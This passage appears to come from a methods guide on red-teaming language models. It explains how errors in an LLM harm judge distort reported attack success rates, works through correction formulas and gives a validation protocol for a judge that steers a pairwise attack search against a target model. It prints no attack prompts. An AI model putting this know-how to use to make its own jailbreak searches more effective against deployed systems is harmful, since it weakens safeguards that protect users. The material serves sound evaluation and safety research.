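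Errors and blocked replies need their own category. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that some red-teaming tools record an attempt as a failure when the evaluator couldn't score it. If successful attacks are more likely to trigger a block or a cut-off reply, recording unscored attempts as failures makes the target look safer than it is.

### Correcting a success rate

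Suppose an archive holds 1,000 prompts, and a held-out judge labels the responses to 920 of them as harmful, for a reported success rate of 92%. People then label a random 50 of the 920 and confirm 35, so the judge's precision is about 70% and about 644 of the flagged responses are harmful. People also label 20 of the 80 unflagged responses and find two harmful ones, which suggests about eight among the 80. The corrected success rate is (644 + 8)/1,000, or about 65%. Because this estimate rests mainly on 50 labels, its margin of error is about 12 points.

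The correction is much larger when attacks rarely work. Noumi and colleagues give an example where 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so it flags 45 + 285 = 330 attempts, of which only 14% are real successes. A second judge then checks the 330. If it catches 85% of the real successes, wrongly flags 10% of the others and makes errors independent of the first judge's, precision rises to 57%. If it repeats the first judge's mistakes, precision stays at 14%. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend a different kind of second check, such as another provider's model or a rule-based test.

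If the team already knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can rearrange the earlier formula for the measured rate to estimate the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 5%. The formula also accounts for the successes that the judge missed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from human-labelled responses and reporting a confidence interval.

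*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero, which happens when the judge is weak. Even in this example, a false-alarm rate of 28% instead of 30% would raise the estimate from 5% to 8%, and a rate of 32% would lower it to under 2%. Measuring a 30% rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 525 labelled harmless responses. A team can reuse those labels for another target only if the judge has the same error rates on both, and those rates often differ.

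*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 14%, meaning that 14% of flagged responses are real successes, and errors are independent, ten flagged responses have a 78% chance of including at least one real success.

### A validation protocol for a harm judge

Before the search, a team can run these tests on responses from the target it plans to attack, including pairs in which both responses are harmful:

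1. Judge about 200 pairs in both orders. Record the swap consistency and estimate the order effect.
2. Judge 50 of those pairs ten times each in the same order, with the settings the loop will use. This separates run-to-run variation from position bias.
3. Compare every pair among 20 responses, which gives 190 pairs and 1,140 triads. Check whether the number of cycles exceeds what a fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts, and repeat any cycle to see whether it keeps the same direction.
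4. Make copies of 100 responses that differ in one surface feature, such as an apology, extra length, a confident tone or a story format. Have people confirm that the harm is unchanged. Compare each copy with its original, then add the same feature to one side of close pairs of different responses.
5. Have at least three people compare a few hundred pairs under a written definition of harm. Fit scores to their verdicts and report the judge's agreement separately for close and distant pairs.

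The team should repeat these tests during the search, on contests drawn at random from its early, middle and late parts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent change in judge accuracy from early to late attack steps, but most of the attacks it tested didn't build on a judge's choices the way a pairwise loop does.

The acceptance rule should be based on the judge's accuracy on late, close pairs. If 10% of candidates are better and the judge is right 80% of the time on such pairs, a lead of four votes is enough for 90% confidence. At 60% accuracy, the required lead is 11 votes, which takes about 54 verdicts per contest, and at 50% no lead is enough.
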